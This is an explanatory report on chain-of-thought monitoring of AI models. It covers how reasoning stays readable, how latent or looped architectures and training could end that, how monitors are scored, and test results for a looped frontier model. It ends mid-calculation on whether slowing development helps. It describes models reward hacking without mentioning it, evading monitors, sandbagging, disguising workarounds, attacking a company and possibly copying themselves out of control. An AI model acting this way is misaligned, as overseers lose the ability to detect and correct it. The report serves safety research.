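# Slowing AI development to keep model reasoning readable, or using the readable period quickly

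## Why model reasoning can be read today, and what could end that

The most capable AI language models write out much of their working, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer a question or take an action. Most of this text is still in ordinary language, usually English, so developers can read it and look for signs that a model is about to cheat on a task or sabotage a piece of code. Many AI safety researchers doubt that this will last. As models improve, they can do more without writing anything down, and some newer designs carry part of their reasoning forward as long lists of numbers, which nobody yet knows how to read reliably. The monitoring window is the period in which the reasoning of frontier models stays readable enough for monitoring to be useful. Researchers disagree about whether to lengthen this window by slowing AI development or to make faster use of it.

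### Why transformers write things down

Almost every frontier model is a transformer, a type of neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer does a little computation on the output of the previous one, and the last layer produces the next token. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so it is the same for hard and easy questions. Qwen3-235B, an unusually deep open model from 2025, has 94 layers. According to *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay from the research group Aether, each layer performs five serial operations (each must wait for the previous one to finish), so Qwen3-235B performs 470 per token.

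Some problems need more steps in a row than that. One example is computing a late value in a sequence that starts with 5, where each new value is the remainder after squaring the previous one and dividing by 1,003: 5, 25, 625, 458, 137, 715 and so on. With a divisor this small, the values soon start to repeat, but for very large divisors, complexity theorists conjecture that the only way to reach a late value is to compute all the earlier ones.

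Suppose, generously, that a model with 94 layers can do one squaring per layer. It can do at most 94 squarings before it has to output something, so if a user asks for the result of a thousand squarings, it can only guess. If it instead writes down the result of the first 90, that number becomes part of its input, and the bottom layer can continue from there. After eleven such notes it has done 990 squarings, and it can do the last ten in the next pass. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens, moves information sideways and up the stack, so it doesn't remove this limit. Information can get from the top layer back to the bottom only through a token that the model has produced.

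Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this precise in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A transformer's depth limits how many serial computations it can do, but writing out T steps raises that limit to T. More exactly, they proved that without a CoT, a transformer of constant depth and constant numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class that shallow circuits can solve in parallel. With T steps of CoT and an internal representation that grows with the logarithm of the input length, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve. They also trained transformers on four tasks, including iterated squaring. On the three tasks that theorists believe are inherently serial, models without a CoT needed very large depth or failed, while models with one succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold.

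Writing out a few steps adds little to what a transformer can compute. Li and colleagues found that a chain whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length leaves the model inside AC⁰. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal similarly found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that logarithmic chains add little, while chains that grow in proportion to the input add real power on sequential problems. A transformer therefore has to write at length to do long serial reasoning. The theorems do not establish whether a human could understand what it writes.

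### How reasoning models came to do this by default

Researchers first got models to write chains of thought by adding a line such as "let's think step by step" to the prompt. Since 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which are language models taught by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer or act. The model attempts many problems, a scoring program rewards the attempts that end in a correct answer, and training makes the kind of text that led to those answers more likely.

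The Chinese company DeepSeek has been unusually open about how training can make a model's reasoning hard to read. Its first attempt, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned from rule-based rewards for correct answers and correct formatting, with no human examples of reasoning, according to a later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The method worked, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the resulting chains of reasoning were hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of conversational, human-style thinking to start from, then trained for consistent language as well as performance.

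This case separates two sources of readability. The first is the enormous amount of human text that models learn from before any reinforcement learning begins, which leaves them with a tendency to use words in roughly the way people do. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* calls this tendency a "natural language prior". R1-Zero kept enough of it for its reasoning to be recognisable as language. The second source is extra training, which DeepSeek used to make the reasoning more readable but could have skipped.

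### What a monitor needs from the text

In chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring, a person or a second AI system reads a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The monitor is nearly always an AI system, because a large deployment produces far more reasoning than staff could read. When the monitor flags something, the developer can block the response, substitute a safer action or send the case for closer review.

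*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper published in July 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, is the standard account of why developers can read model reasoning today and why they may lose that ability. Korbak and colleagues pointed out that models often state their intention before they exploit a flaw in their training or manipulate data, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". Developers have also used chains of thought to notice that a model has recognised that it is being tested, or that it failed a task only because the testing software had a bug.

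A common and correct objection is that chains of thought are not faithful, meaning that they do not accurately represent the computation that produced the answer. The evidence for this is good. In the usual experiment, a researcher adds a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, the chain of thought counts as faithful only if it mentions the hint, and often it does not. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* also trained models in environments with exploitable scoring flaws. The models learned to use the exploits, and in most of the environments they almost never mentioned doing so.

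Monitorability differs from faithfulness in that it measures how reliably a monitor can detect something about a model's behaviour, here from its CoT. Suppose a model is repairing a failing program. Most of the computation behind each line of code happens inside the layers and is never written out, so the CoT is a poor record of how the model worked. But if the model writes in its CoT that it would be easier to special-case the test, that remark is enough for a monitor to flag the shortcut. A CoT can also be faithful without being monitorable, for example if it is a complete and accurate derivation in a private shorthand that the monitor can't read.

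METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, asked in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) whether the CoT holds enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and concluded from its experiments that it might. It suggests treating the CoT more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning than as the model's narrative about itself. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a related objection to the hint experiments, arguing that leaving a hint out of a written summary is not the same as misrepresenting the reasoning. In the online discussion of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, one reader observed that the failures the paper reports all involve very little hidden reasoning. A model can easily notice a hint or take a simple exploit within one pass through its layers, but it probably can't work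 out in one pass how to deceive a developer over many steps without getting caught.

That reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it concedes something.

 Simple misbehaviour can pass a monitor unseen, and some simple misbehaviour is harmful.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) splits monitorability into legibility, which is whether a human can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a human would need to reach the same output. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, had a language model grade chains of thought on both, and several frontier models scored high on difficult benchmarks. They warned that the method measures default behaviour and does not replace tests on models that are trying to evade a monitor.

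### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why models write out their reasoning. The first is necessity: if a task takes more serial steps than the model's layers allow, the model has to use its chain of thought (CoT) as working memory. Humans can by default understand the CoT because of the model's natural language prior. They call this combination the externalized reasoning property. The need for a CoT rests on the architecture and on theorems like those of Li and colleagues, but the CoT's readability is an observation about current models, and more training could change it.

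The other reason is propensity, the tendency of models to write out their reasoning even when they could do without it. Korbak (2025) added in a November talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, that models often fail to keep a piece of information out of the CoT even when a user tells them to. This tendency makes monitoring useful on easier tasks, but it is only a habit, and a model that knows about the monitor might come to override it.

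Nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity. The difference matters because monitoring that relies on necessity would hold up much better if a model tried to conceal its reasoning. But necessity guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, so a model could still keep the incriminating part in its layers and write out harmless-looking work. Necessity also covers only harms that need long reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the worst ones do. They think it likely for sabotage, or for a model copying itself out of a developer's control, since both require planning and avoiding detection. As models get better at reasoning within a single pass, fewer tasks will force them to write their reasoning out.

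### Four ways to lose it

The position paper lists four routes by which readable reasoning could disappear. Three of them run through training.

Chains of thought may drift away from ordinary language. Chatbots used to be trained almost entirely on text that humans had written or rated. Reinforcement learning on outcomes rewards a correct answer however the model reached it, even if the model used words in unusual ways. R1-Zero's mixing of languages is a mild example. Korbak said in his talk that models already use some words idiosyncratically, though he thought it unclear how much this hampers monitors.

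Developers may also train the CoT directly, to make it shorter, tidier or less offensive. This risks improving the text without improving the model's behaviour. According to Korbak's summary, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in March 2025 that using a CoT monitor as part of the reward during training makes the CoT harder to monitor.

Indirect pressure is harder to avoid because it can arise without anyone deciding to apply it. The same weights produce the CoT and the final answer, so training the answer to look good may change the CoT too. Human raters who see the reasoning may prefer answers with pleasant reasoning. Even if a developer uses a monitor only to find and fix flaws in training environments, this causes some selection over successive training runs, because the remaining flaws are those that models exploited without mentioning it in the CoT.

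The remaining route is architecture, which Korbak called "probably most worrying". Training pressure can wear away a model's propensity to write out its reasoning and the meaning of the words it writes, while a design that lets it reason at length without text removes the necessity of writing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, recommended in its *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers prefer architectures that need a CoT for serial reasoning until interpretability research, the study of models' internal numbers, offers comparable insight. The recommendation applies "all else equal", but a developer that keeps its models readable may give up some performance, a loss known as the monitorability tax. There can also be safety reasons to supervise the CoT directly. Korbak and colleagues find it plausible that doing so could improve a model's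 behaviour enough to justify some loss of monitorability.

### Three designs for reasoning without text

Latent reasoning is reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers without writing it as text. Designs that use it differ greatly in how much they hide, and the clearest way to tell them apart is by what each passes from one step to the next.

In an ordinary model, the top layer outputs a single vector, a list of numbers called the hidden state, which determines a token that becomes the next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), which skips the token and feeds the hidden state straight back in as the next input. After a set number of these "continuous thoughts", the model returns to text. They trained it by starting with written reasoning and replacing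 the written steps with continuous thoughts in stages.

Coconut's results were mixed. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, a small GPT-2 model got 34.1% right with continuous thoughts and 42.9% with a written CoT, though the continuous version used about 8 steps and the written one 25 tokens. On ProsQA, a logic test that the same researchers devised, Coconut scored 97.0% and the written CoT 77.5%. But a variant with blank filler tokens in place of the continuous thoughts scored 96.6% on ProsQA, so much of the gain probably came from the staged training. Without the stages, accuracy on GSM8k fell to 14.4%, below that of a model with no reasoning steps, so Coconut had to learn from readable reasoning before it could work without it. *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the lack of correct examples of latent thinking to train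 on.

Recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs the same layers several times before it produces each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with three parts. An opening block P turns the input x into an internal representation e = P(x). A recurrent block R then updates a state s, which starts as random noise, r times over:

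sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, r

A closing block turns the last state into a prediction of the next token. The opening and closing blocks have two layers each and the recurrent block has four, so r loops give an effective depth of 2 + 4r + 2 layers, or 132 layers with 32 loops. The 3.5-billion-parameter model improved on reasoning benchmarks with more loops, up to a computing load equal to that of a 50-billion-parameter model.

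The loop passes the state s forward only while the model is producing a single token. The model still writes that token at the end, and a CoT can still run from token to token. Looping appeals to developers partly because it saves context. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) compares methods and notes that a written chain takes up more of the model's context the longer it gets, while looping takes up none. Geiping and colleagues also hope that looping will capture kinds of reasoning that people cannot easily put into words, which a monitor would miss.

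Astral Codex Ten gave a reassuring view of looping in a September 2026 post about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which uses a modest amount of it. If a four-layer model runs its two middle layers three times, the data pass through eight layers, so the model is no worse for a monitor than an ordinary eight-layer model. The same comparison would not offer the same reassurance about a model that looped a thousand times.

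*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes the full version, called neuralese recurrence. Its imagined model repeatedly sends internal vectors back to its early layers over a long task, and keeps its long-term memory as vectors too. The appeal is that neuralese could transmit over 1,000 times more information per step than text. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, one token carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, roughly the size of a single number inside the model, while the vectors that pass between layers contain thousands of such numbers. It is less certain that a model could use all of that information. The Aether essay raises the possibility that tokens discard mostly what the model does not need.

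AI 2027 suggests that no leading company had adopted neuralese when the scenario was written, and offers a guess as to why. When a transformer learns from existing text, every word of the passage is already available, so it can process all the positions at once. With neuralese, each position needs a vector that only the previous position can supply, so training has to go one token at a time. The scenario predicts that neuralese will be a much better trade by April 2027, partly because reinforcement learning, where this handicap matters less, will take up more of training. It also allows that the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason in mostly faithful English, in which case its story would be considerably more optimistic.

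Looping and neuralese differ in how many serial operations a model can do without passing through readable text. The Aether essay reserves the word neuralese for models that can do more than 10,000. At five operations per layer, Geiping's model does 660 with 32 loops, and it would need about 500 loops per token to pass 10,000. The important quantity for monitoring is how much computation fits between one piece of readable text and the next. Researchers call this opaque serial depth and have begun to measure it.

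### Two responses

If readable reasoning is valuable and may be temporary, one response is for governments or developers to delay AI progress in general, or opaque architectures in particular, so that monitoring works for longer. The other is to study readable models intensively while they exist and build safety methods that will still work when the reasoning can no longer be read. Korbak ended his talk by recommending that people use the opportunity while it lasts and also try to extend it. These two aims conflict when a decision about the pace of development helps one but hurts the other.

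People sometimes call the quick response "racing", which can mean either doing more safety research on today's models or building more capable models sooner. A developer can do either without the other. More safety research makes more use of the readable period. Faster capabilities work may supply better research tools, but it also brings forward the models and architectures that could end that period.

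## How fast monitorability is falling, and why

In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its models' reasoning was fairly easy to monitor and that reinforcement learning was not making it much harder. Less than nine months later it released GPT-6 Astra and reported a substantial decrease in monitorability. The two reports use largely the same tests, so the fall is probably real, but OpenAI and outside researchers disagree about its cause.

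### Testing a monitor

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues test whether a monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking, can tell from another model's output whether that model did a particular thing, such as cheating or relying on a hint. The monitor may see only the CoT, only the actions and final answer, or all of these. To score the monitor's verdict, the researchers have to know what the model actually did.

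The outcome sometimes shows what a monitor should find in a model's reasoning. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated. Other problems have only a few known solutions. Experts took a set of mathematics and physics problems and listed the theorems that could solve each problem, so when a model answered correctly, a good monitor should have found one of those theorems in its reasoning.

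Influence is harder to establish, because nobody can directly observe whether a hint changed a model's answer. Guan and colleagues run the same question with and without the hint and compare the answers. Suppose a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint, because it is guessing among four options, and 85% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least 85 − 25 = 60 percentage points, or about 71% (60/85) of the answers that match it. Nobody can tell which answers those are, so a monitor receives the maximum sensitivity score if it flags at least 71% of the matching answers.

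Guan and colleagues calculate the final score for most tests by multiplying the true positive rate (the share of bad runs that the monitor flags) by the true negative rate (the share of good runs that it clears). A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. More familiar measures would mislead because models differ in how often they misbehave. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of bad runs and clears 99% of good ones. If half the runs are bad, almost all its alarms are correct. If only one run in a hundred is bad, half its alarms are false, although the monitor is no worse. It scores 0.98 in both cases, so the score can be used to compare a well-behaved model with a badly behaved one.

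As a check, the researchers also trained some models with rewards that acted directly on the chain of thought, and the tests detected the resulting loss of monitorability.

### Reasoning length, training and model size

The clearest result was that longer chains of thought are easier to monitor. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and answers, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. Monitorability was low when a model wrote little, and Guan and colleagues doubted that developers could safely rely on monitoring in that case unless monitors became much better.

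One test shows why the length of a model's reasoning matters. Models were given tasks that were impossible because a tool or a piece of information was missing, and monitors missed some cases in which a model falsely claimed to have finished. A model needs hardly any reasoning to tell that lie, so it doesn't need to write down anything incriminating.

Reinforcement learning did less damage to monitorability than many researchers had feared. In two of OpenAI's frontier training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and changed little afterwards, according to the company's post *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). OpenAI warned that two runs are a small sample and that much larger runs might behave differently.

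To test the effect of model size, OpenAI trained models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of a hundred, then gave each the same reinforcement learning. A larger model does more computation for every token it writes, so more of its reasoning can stay inside its layers. OpenAI found that it could replace a large model running at low reasoning effort with a smaller one that reasoned for longer. The smaller model was easier to monitor and only slightly less capable, but it used more computing power. This tradeoff is a measured example of the monitorability tax. The evidence is weak because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend.

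In late 2025, a developer could make a model easier to monitor by letting it write more. OpenAI also recovered some monitorability afterward by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had relied on the hint, and giving the monitor the CoT that the model wrote before answering. Both methods depend on the model putting the relevant facts in its CoT when it has room.

### Control over the chain of thought

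A model that can control what its CoT contains could leave those facts out. OpenAI tested for this ability in March 2026 with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lower case or avoiding a certain word. CoT controllability is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

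In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% on following instructions about how to write their chain of thought (CoT). They usually understood the instructions, and many noted in the CoT that they were breaking them but kept doing so. OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that can't keep a single word out of its reasoning when a user asks will probably also struggle to keep out a plan.

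Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning. Longer reasoning and more training both reduced that control. Over a reinforcement learning run on OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, controllability fell by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised controllability slightly. OpenAI said it didn't know why controllability was so low or whether it would stay low, and proposed using it as an early warning.

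Scores had already risen steeply across the company's own models, which was a warning sign. In a research note for METR, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) pointed out that GPT-5 scored 2.6%, GPT-5.1 6.0% and GPT-5.2 15.4%, so the highest score in the March study was the latest point in that rise.

Controllability is only a proxy for monitorability, and some kinds of it may be harmless. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, separated the ability to add or restyle text from the ability to suppress it. Across twelve models, those better at one were, if anything, worse at the other. Models better at adding and restyling text tended to be more monitorable, while those better at suppression were often less so. Twelve models are too few to establish this pattern firmly, but it makes sense, because a model that can number its sentences on request hasn't shown that it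 can hide anything. A combined score mixes the two abilities, so a developer that sees it rise should check suppression separately and measure monitorability directly.

### The report about recurrent depth

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, or looping. No frontier developer was known to have used the technique in a flagship model before.

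Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, collected immediate reactions for Fortune. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the decision "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

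Several of the experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent. If OpenAI made looping normal, other companies could copy it and loop many more times. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose *AI 2027* had imagined a company adopting neuralese in March 2027, asked OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

Looping does not remove the chain of thought, and Astra still writes one. Some of the coverage made looping sound like neuralese. Kahn, for example, wrongly wrote that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer.

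Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He wrote that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race into unmonitorability, and that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the longest chain of operations the model performs to produce one token. OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4, but if it had 100 layers, to take a hypothetical number, a model twice as deep would have the equivalent of 200. At the Aether essay's count of five serial operations per layer, that is 1,000 operations, a tenth of the essay's threshold for neuralese.

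Kokotajlo welcomed the low depth but still worried about the direction. Pachocki partly agreed. He expected CoT monitoring to get harder, though "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and said OpenAI was working on ways to strengthen it.

### What the tests of Astra found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Guan and colleagues' tests and a few newer ones. For most CoT lengths, a monitor that read only the CoT did worse on Astra than on Sol.

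Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less than Sol. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, which gave the monitor less evidence. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. At medium reasoning effort, a setting users might choose, Astra scored lower in almost every test.

CoT length does not fully explain the fall in monitorability. In one test, the model diagnoses a patient, and half the prompts include the patient's own opinion about the illness. That opinion shifted Astra's answers, but even its long CoTs often gave what looked like an independent medical reason for the diagnosis. In the impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe workarounds as normal restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly called them ways around the constraint. Astra's wording misleads a monitor, though OpenAI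 noted that it is not necessarily deliberate concealment.

Astra's actions were easier to judge than Sol's. Some of this was a real improvement, since its final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them, and some came from quirks in particular tests. The gain did not make up for the loss in the chain of thought, so a monitor that saw everything still did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths.

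The change in controllability was much larger. OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, because longer ones are harder to control and Astra writes shorter ones, so a simple average would have exaggerated the difference. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. These figures can't be combined with the March range into a single trend, because they cover only one band of lengths and leave out the coding and tool-use tasks.

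In its own evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that Astra followed instructions about its CoT in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. UK AISI also estimated each model's time horizon on competition mathematics problems solved without written reasoning. A time horizon of 10 minutes means that the model solves half of the problems that take a person 10 minutes. Sol's horizon was 3.6 minutes and Astra's was 30.9, almost a ninefold increase in one generation.

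This number matters more than any other for the monitoring window because it limits which problems require a model to write anything down. It is also uncertain, since UK AISI warned of some chance that contamination (problems or solutions appearing in the training data) inflated Astra's result. But OpenAI's own tests are consistent with that result, and they include tasks that demand an immediate numerical answer, where a model can't move its reasoning into another part of its output.

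UK AISI could still generally follow Astra's raw reasoning. It described the reasoning as more compressed than in earlier models, with more unclear phrases, and had preliminary evidence that it became harder to read in the later turns of a long task. UK AISI had limited time and could not complete its agentic evaluations, in which a model acts over many steps with tools, so it made no claim about how monitorable Astra is overall. This is a serious gap because sabotage would matter most in long tasks with tools.

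According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could sometimes evade monitors under adversarial testing, mostly when OpenAI told it to. Monitors that also saw its actions were much harder to evade than those that read only the CoT. In the sabotage tests, specialised monitors with access to everything caught nearly every attempt, since code that disables a safeguard is suspicious whatever the model writes about it. They could not reliably catch sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), because a deliberate wrong answer looks exactly like an honest mistake, and often only the reasoning behind it distinguishes the two.

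OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside text about something else. When a secondary task was hard enough to require a CoT, a monitor with access to everything always detected that the model was working on it. OpenAI concluded that the risk may be largely confined to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. That conclusion is a little too optimistic, because a model that needs a CoT could still write out only the harmless-looking parts of a plan. Even if it is right, the set of tasks that need no written reasoning has just grown, perhaps ninefold by UK AISI's measure of length.

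### What caused the fall

OpenAI's researchers attribute the drop in monitorability mainly to general gains in capability. Korbak, one of them, cited a jump in intelligence and ruled out the architecture and direct pressure on the chain of thought (CoT) as causes. OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra's greater control over its CoT correlates with its greater ability to work without one.

The two abilities could easily be connected. A model that can solve a problem in its layers doesn't need its CoT to solve it, and can fill the CoT with whatever a user asks for. In one of OpenAI's examples, the instruction was to think about anything except the question. GPT-5.5 Thinking and Sol drifted back to the question, while Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. Better reasoning within a single pass would also explain why Astra writes less, and it fits the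 2025 result on model size.

But we can't conclude from the correlation that capability in general is responsible, because recurrent depth would produce the same correlation. Extra loops let a model do more before it writes a token, which is the ability that increased. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause the change in controllability, but that claim doesn't cover whether looping affected what Astra can do without a CoT.

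Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 doesn't settle the matter either, because explaining the difference between Sol and Astra requires knowing how much deeper Astra is than Sol. If Sol had half the depth of GPT-4 and Astra had twice the depth, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. The real ratio may well be close to one, and OpenAI, which knows it, could publish it.

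A second difficulty for OpenAI's explanation is that the effect of reinforcement learning reversed. In the March study, more reinforcement learning made models worse at controlling their CoT, but OpenAI found that Astra, unlike its predecessors, got better at it during reinforcement learning. Perhaps there is a threshold, and a model gains control once it no longer needs the CoT for most tasks. It is at least as plausible that something about the training changed. OpenAI says that its alignment work on Astra extended from the composition of the pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning, so both of the other suspected causes changed at the same time as capability.

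One cause is accidental training pressure. A developer that has decided never to reward or punish a model's chain of thought (CoT) may still do so by mistake, because training systems are large and complicated. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, this happened to Claude Mythos Preview in around 8% of training episodes, and it was at least the second independent incident at Anthropic. The company has acknowledged the error. Redwood argues that it significantly reduces confidence that the model's reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave. The incident shows that such accidents happen at a leading developer, but it doesn't show how much harm this one did.

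Low controllability is easy to lose, and very little training pressure may be enough. Nishimura-Gasparian trained four open models, each on 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions about its form. Average controllability on CoT-Control, which uses different instructions from the training examples, rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The size of the effect suggests that the models already had the ability and that training only brought it out. Frontier developers are unlikely to train for this on purpose, and the experiment did not test whether the models became harder to monitor.

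OpenAI says it is fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of the chain of thought (CoT). Indirect pressure from training on a model's other outputs is harder to rule out. Pachocki has written that models now mix their reasoning with tool calls and messages to people and other AI systems, and that developers have to supervise many of these exchanges. A developer could therefore cause the decline in monitorability without breaking its own rule against grading the CoT directly.

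The remaining possible cause is pretraining data. Since 2025, people have published a great deal about how AI companies read their models' reasoning, and some of it is likely to end up in new models' pretraining data. Van Deventer and colleagues cite an experiment by Haskins and colleagues (2026), who trained models on documents about monitoring. Models with higher CoT controllability were more likely to obscure their reasoning afterwards. The data could therefore give models a reason to hide their reasoning, while controllability makes them able to do it. The timing suggests this isn't the full explanation, because the effect of a change in pretraining data should already be visible before reinforcement learning begins, and Astra's controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning.

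### Evidence that would separate the causes

The easiest way to look for the cause would be to test the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training. OpenAI has already tracked Astra's controllability over reinforcement learning. It could do the same for monitorability and for what the model can do without a CoT, then publish all three curves beside Sol's. If Astra could already solve much harder problems without a CoT when reinforcement learning began, that part of the change must come from pretraining or architecture. If the three curves moved together only later, the training tasks and their grading would be the most likely causes.

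To test the role of looping, a developer could train two smaller, otherwise similar models on the same data, one looped and one not, and compare them at the same level of general capability. Some looped models also allow a simpler test. Geiping and colleagues ran theirs with different numbers of loops after training, so a researcher could reduce the number of loops and see whether the model goes back to writing out its reasoning. If looping turned out to be responsible, a developer could address the problem by limiting depth in its next model.

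A developer can find accidental pressure on the CoT by searching its training logs for episodes in which a grading system had access to it, then retrain from an earlier copy of the model without those episodes. Anthropic's accident is a natural experiment because it left about 92% of episodes unaffected. If the affected episodes came from particular kinds of task, the model's reasoning should be less informative on those tasks than on others. Accidental pressure would be the easiest cause to fix. A developer would need better checks on its training system but would lose almost no capability.

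To test the data explanation, researchers could train a small model on pretraining text with documents about monitoring removed, then compare it with one trained on the full text. The difference should be largest when the models are told that a monitor is present. Filtering requires few resources if it works, but the subject is hard to remove completely, and a capable model might infer on its own that developers read its reasoning.

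General capability is the hardest cause to confirm, because it is inferred by ruling out the others. The best positive evidence would be monitorability falling at about the same level of capability in every company's models. Those models differ in architecture, data and training, so a mistake at OpenAI could hardly be the reason. Outsiders can't easily make this comparison today. Guan and colleagues had to leave out the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and the Claude 4 models because those companies share only summaries of the reasoning. Even the summaries can be missing, as up to 80% were on long simulated cyber tasks in UK AISI's tests of Astra. UK AISI's estimate of the no-CoT time horizon also needs repeating on problems written after Astra's training, because if Astra had already seen the problems, the jump would look too large for ordinary progress to explain.

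Several of these causes may have acted together. A developer could reverse some of the decline by correcting its logs, data or architecture, but those repairs won't reverse any decline caused by capability itself. For that, the developer would have to use smaller models that write more, as in OpenAI's 2025 comparison, or pause making its models more capable.

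## When slowing down lengthens the window, and when it does not

Slowing AI development gives researchers more time with readable models only if the end of the window depends on how capable the models are. If the window ends on a date that the slowdown doesn't affect, researchers get no extra time and have only weaker models to study before then. If it ends because developers choose designs whose reasoning nobody can read, restricting those designs can keep the window open while other development continues at full speed.

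A small calculation makes these differences precise. It is this report's own illustration, not a published forecast, so the relationships between its numbers matter more than their values.

### Research output and the speed of progress

Let c be the capability of the best AI models and s the speed at which it grows. If today's level is c₀, capability after t years is c₀ + st. Let p(c) be the amount of useful safety research that people can do per year with readable models of capability c, counting only research that needs readable reasoning. The total output, Q, is p added up over the whole window.

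Output per year probably rises with capability. Stronger AI models can do more of the work, such as writing code and running experiments. They are also more relevant subjects, since studying how a weak model plans a deception may reveal little about a strong one. Nobody knows how steep the rise is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on real tasks from its own work, according to a November 2026 report summarised in its *Our latest work*. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index. A higher score on such an index may therefore add less to research than one would expect.

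### When a capability level closes the window

Suppose monitoring stops being useful once models reach some capability c*, because by then they can do most tasks without writing anything down. In a short time dt, researchers produce p(c) dt of research, while capability rises by dc = s dt. Replacing dt with dc/s gives

Q = ∫ p(c)/s dc, from c₀ to c*.

Since s is constant, Q is 1/s times an integral that depends only on the starting capability c₀ and the capability c* at which the window closes. Halving s therefore doubles Q, whatever the shape of p. Capability still passes through every level between c₀ and c*, but researchers have twice as long at each.

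This also holds if the window closes gradually. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor but still largely readable, which looks more like a gradual decline than a sudden one. Multiplying p(c) by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as readability disappears accounts for this. The total is smaller, but halving the speed still doubles it.

A more serious problem is that researchers may run out of good questions about models of a given level. If research output at each level grew only with the square root of the time spent there, halving the speed of development would raise total output by about 41% instead of 100%. The formula also applies only to the part of the decline that capability causes, and the evidence on Astra doesn't yet separate that part from the effects of training and architecture.

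### When a date closes the window

Now suppose the window closes after T years however capable the models are by then. This could happen to a developer whose rivals adopt opaque designs on their own schedule, if it has to copy them to keep up. The output is

Q = ∫ p(c₀ + st) dt, from 0 to T.

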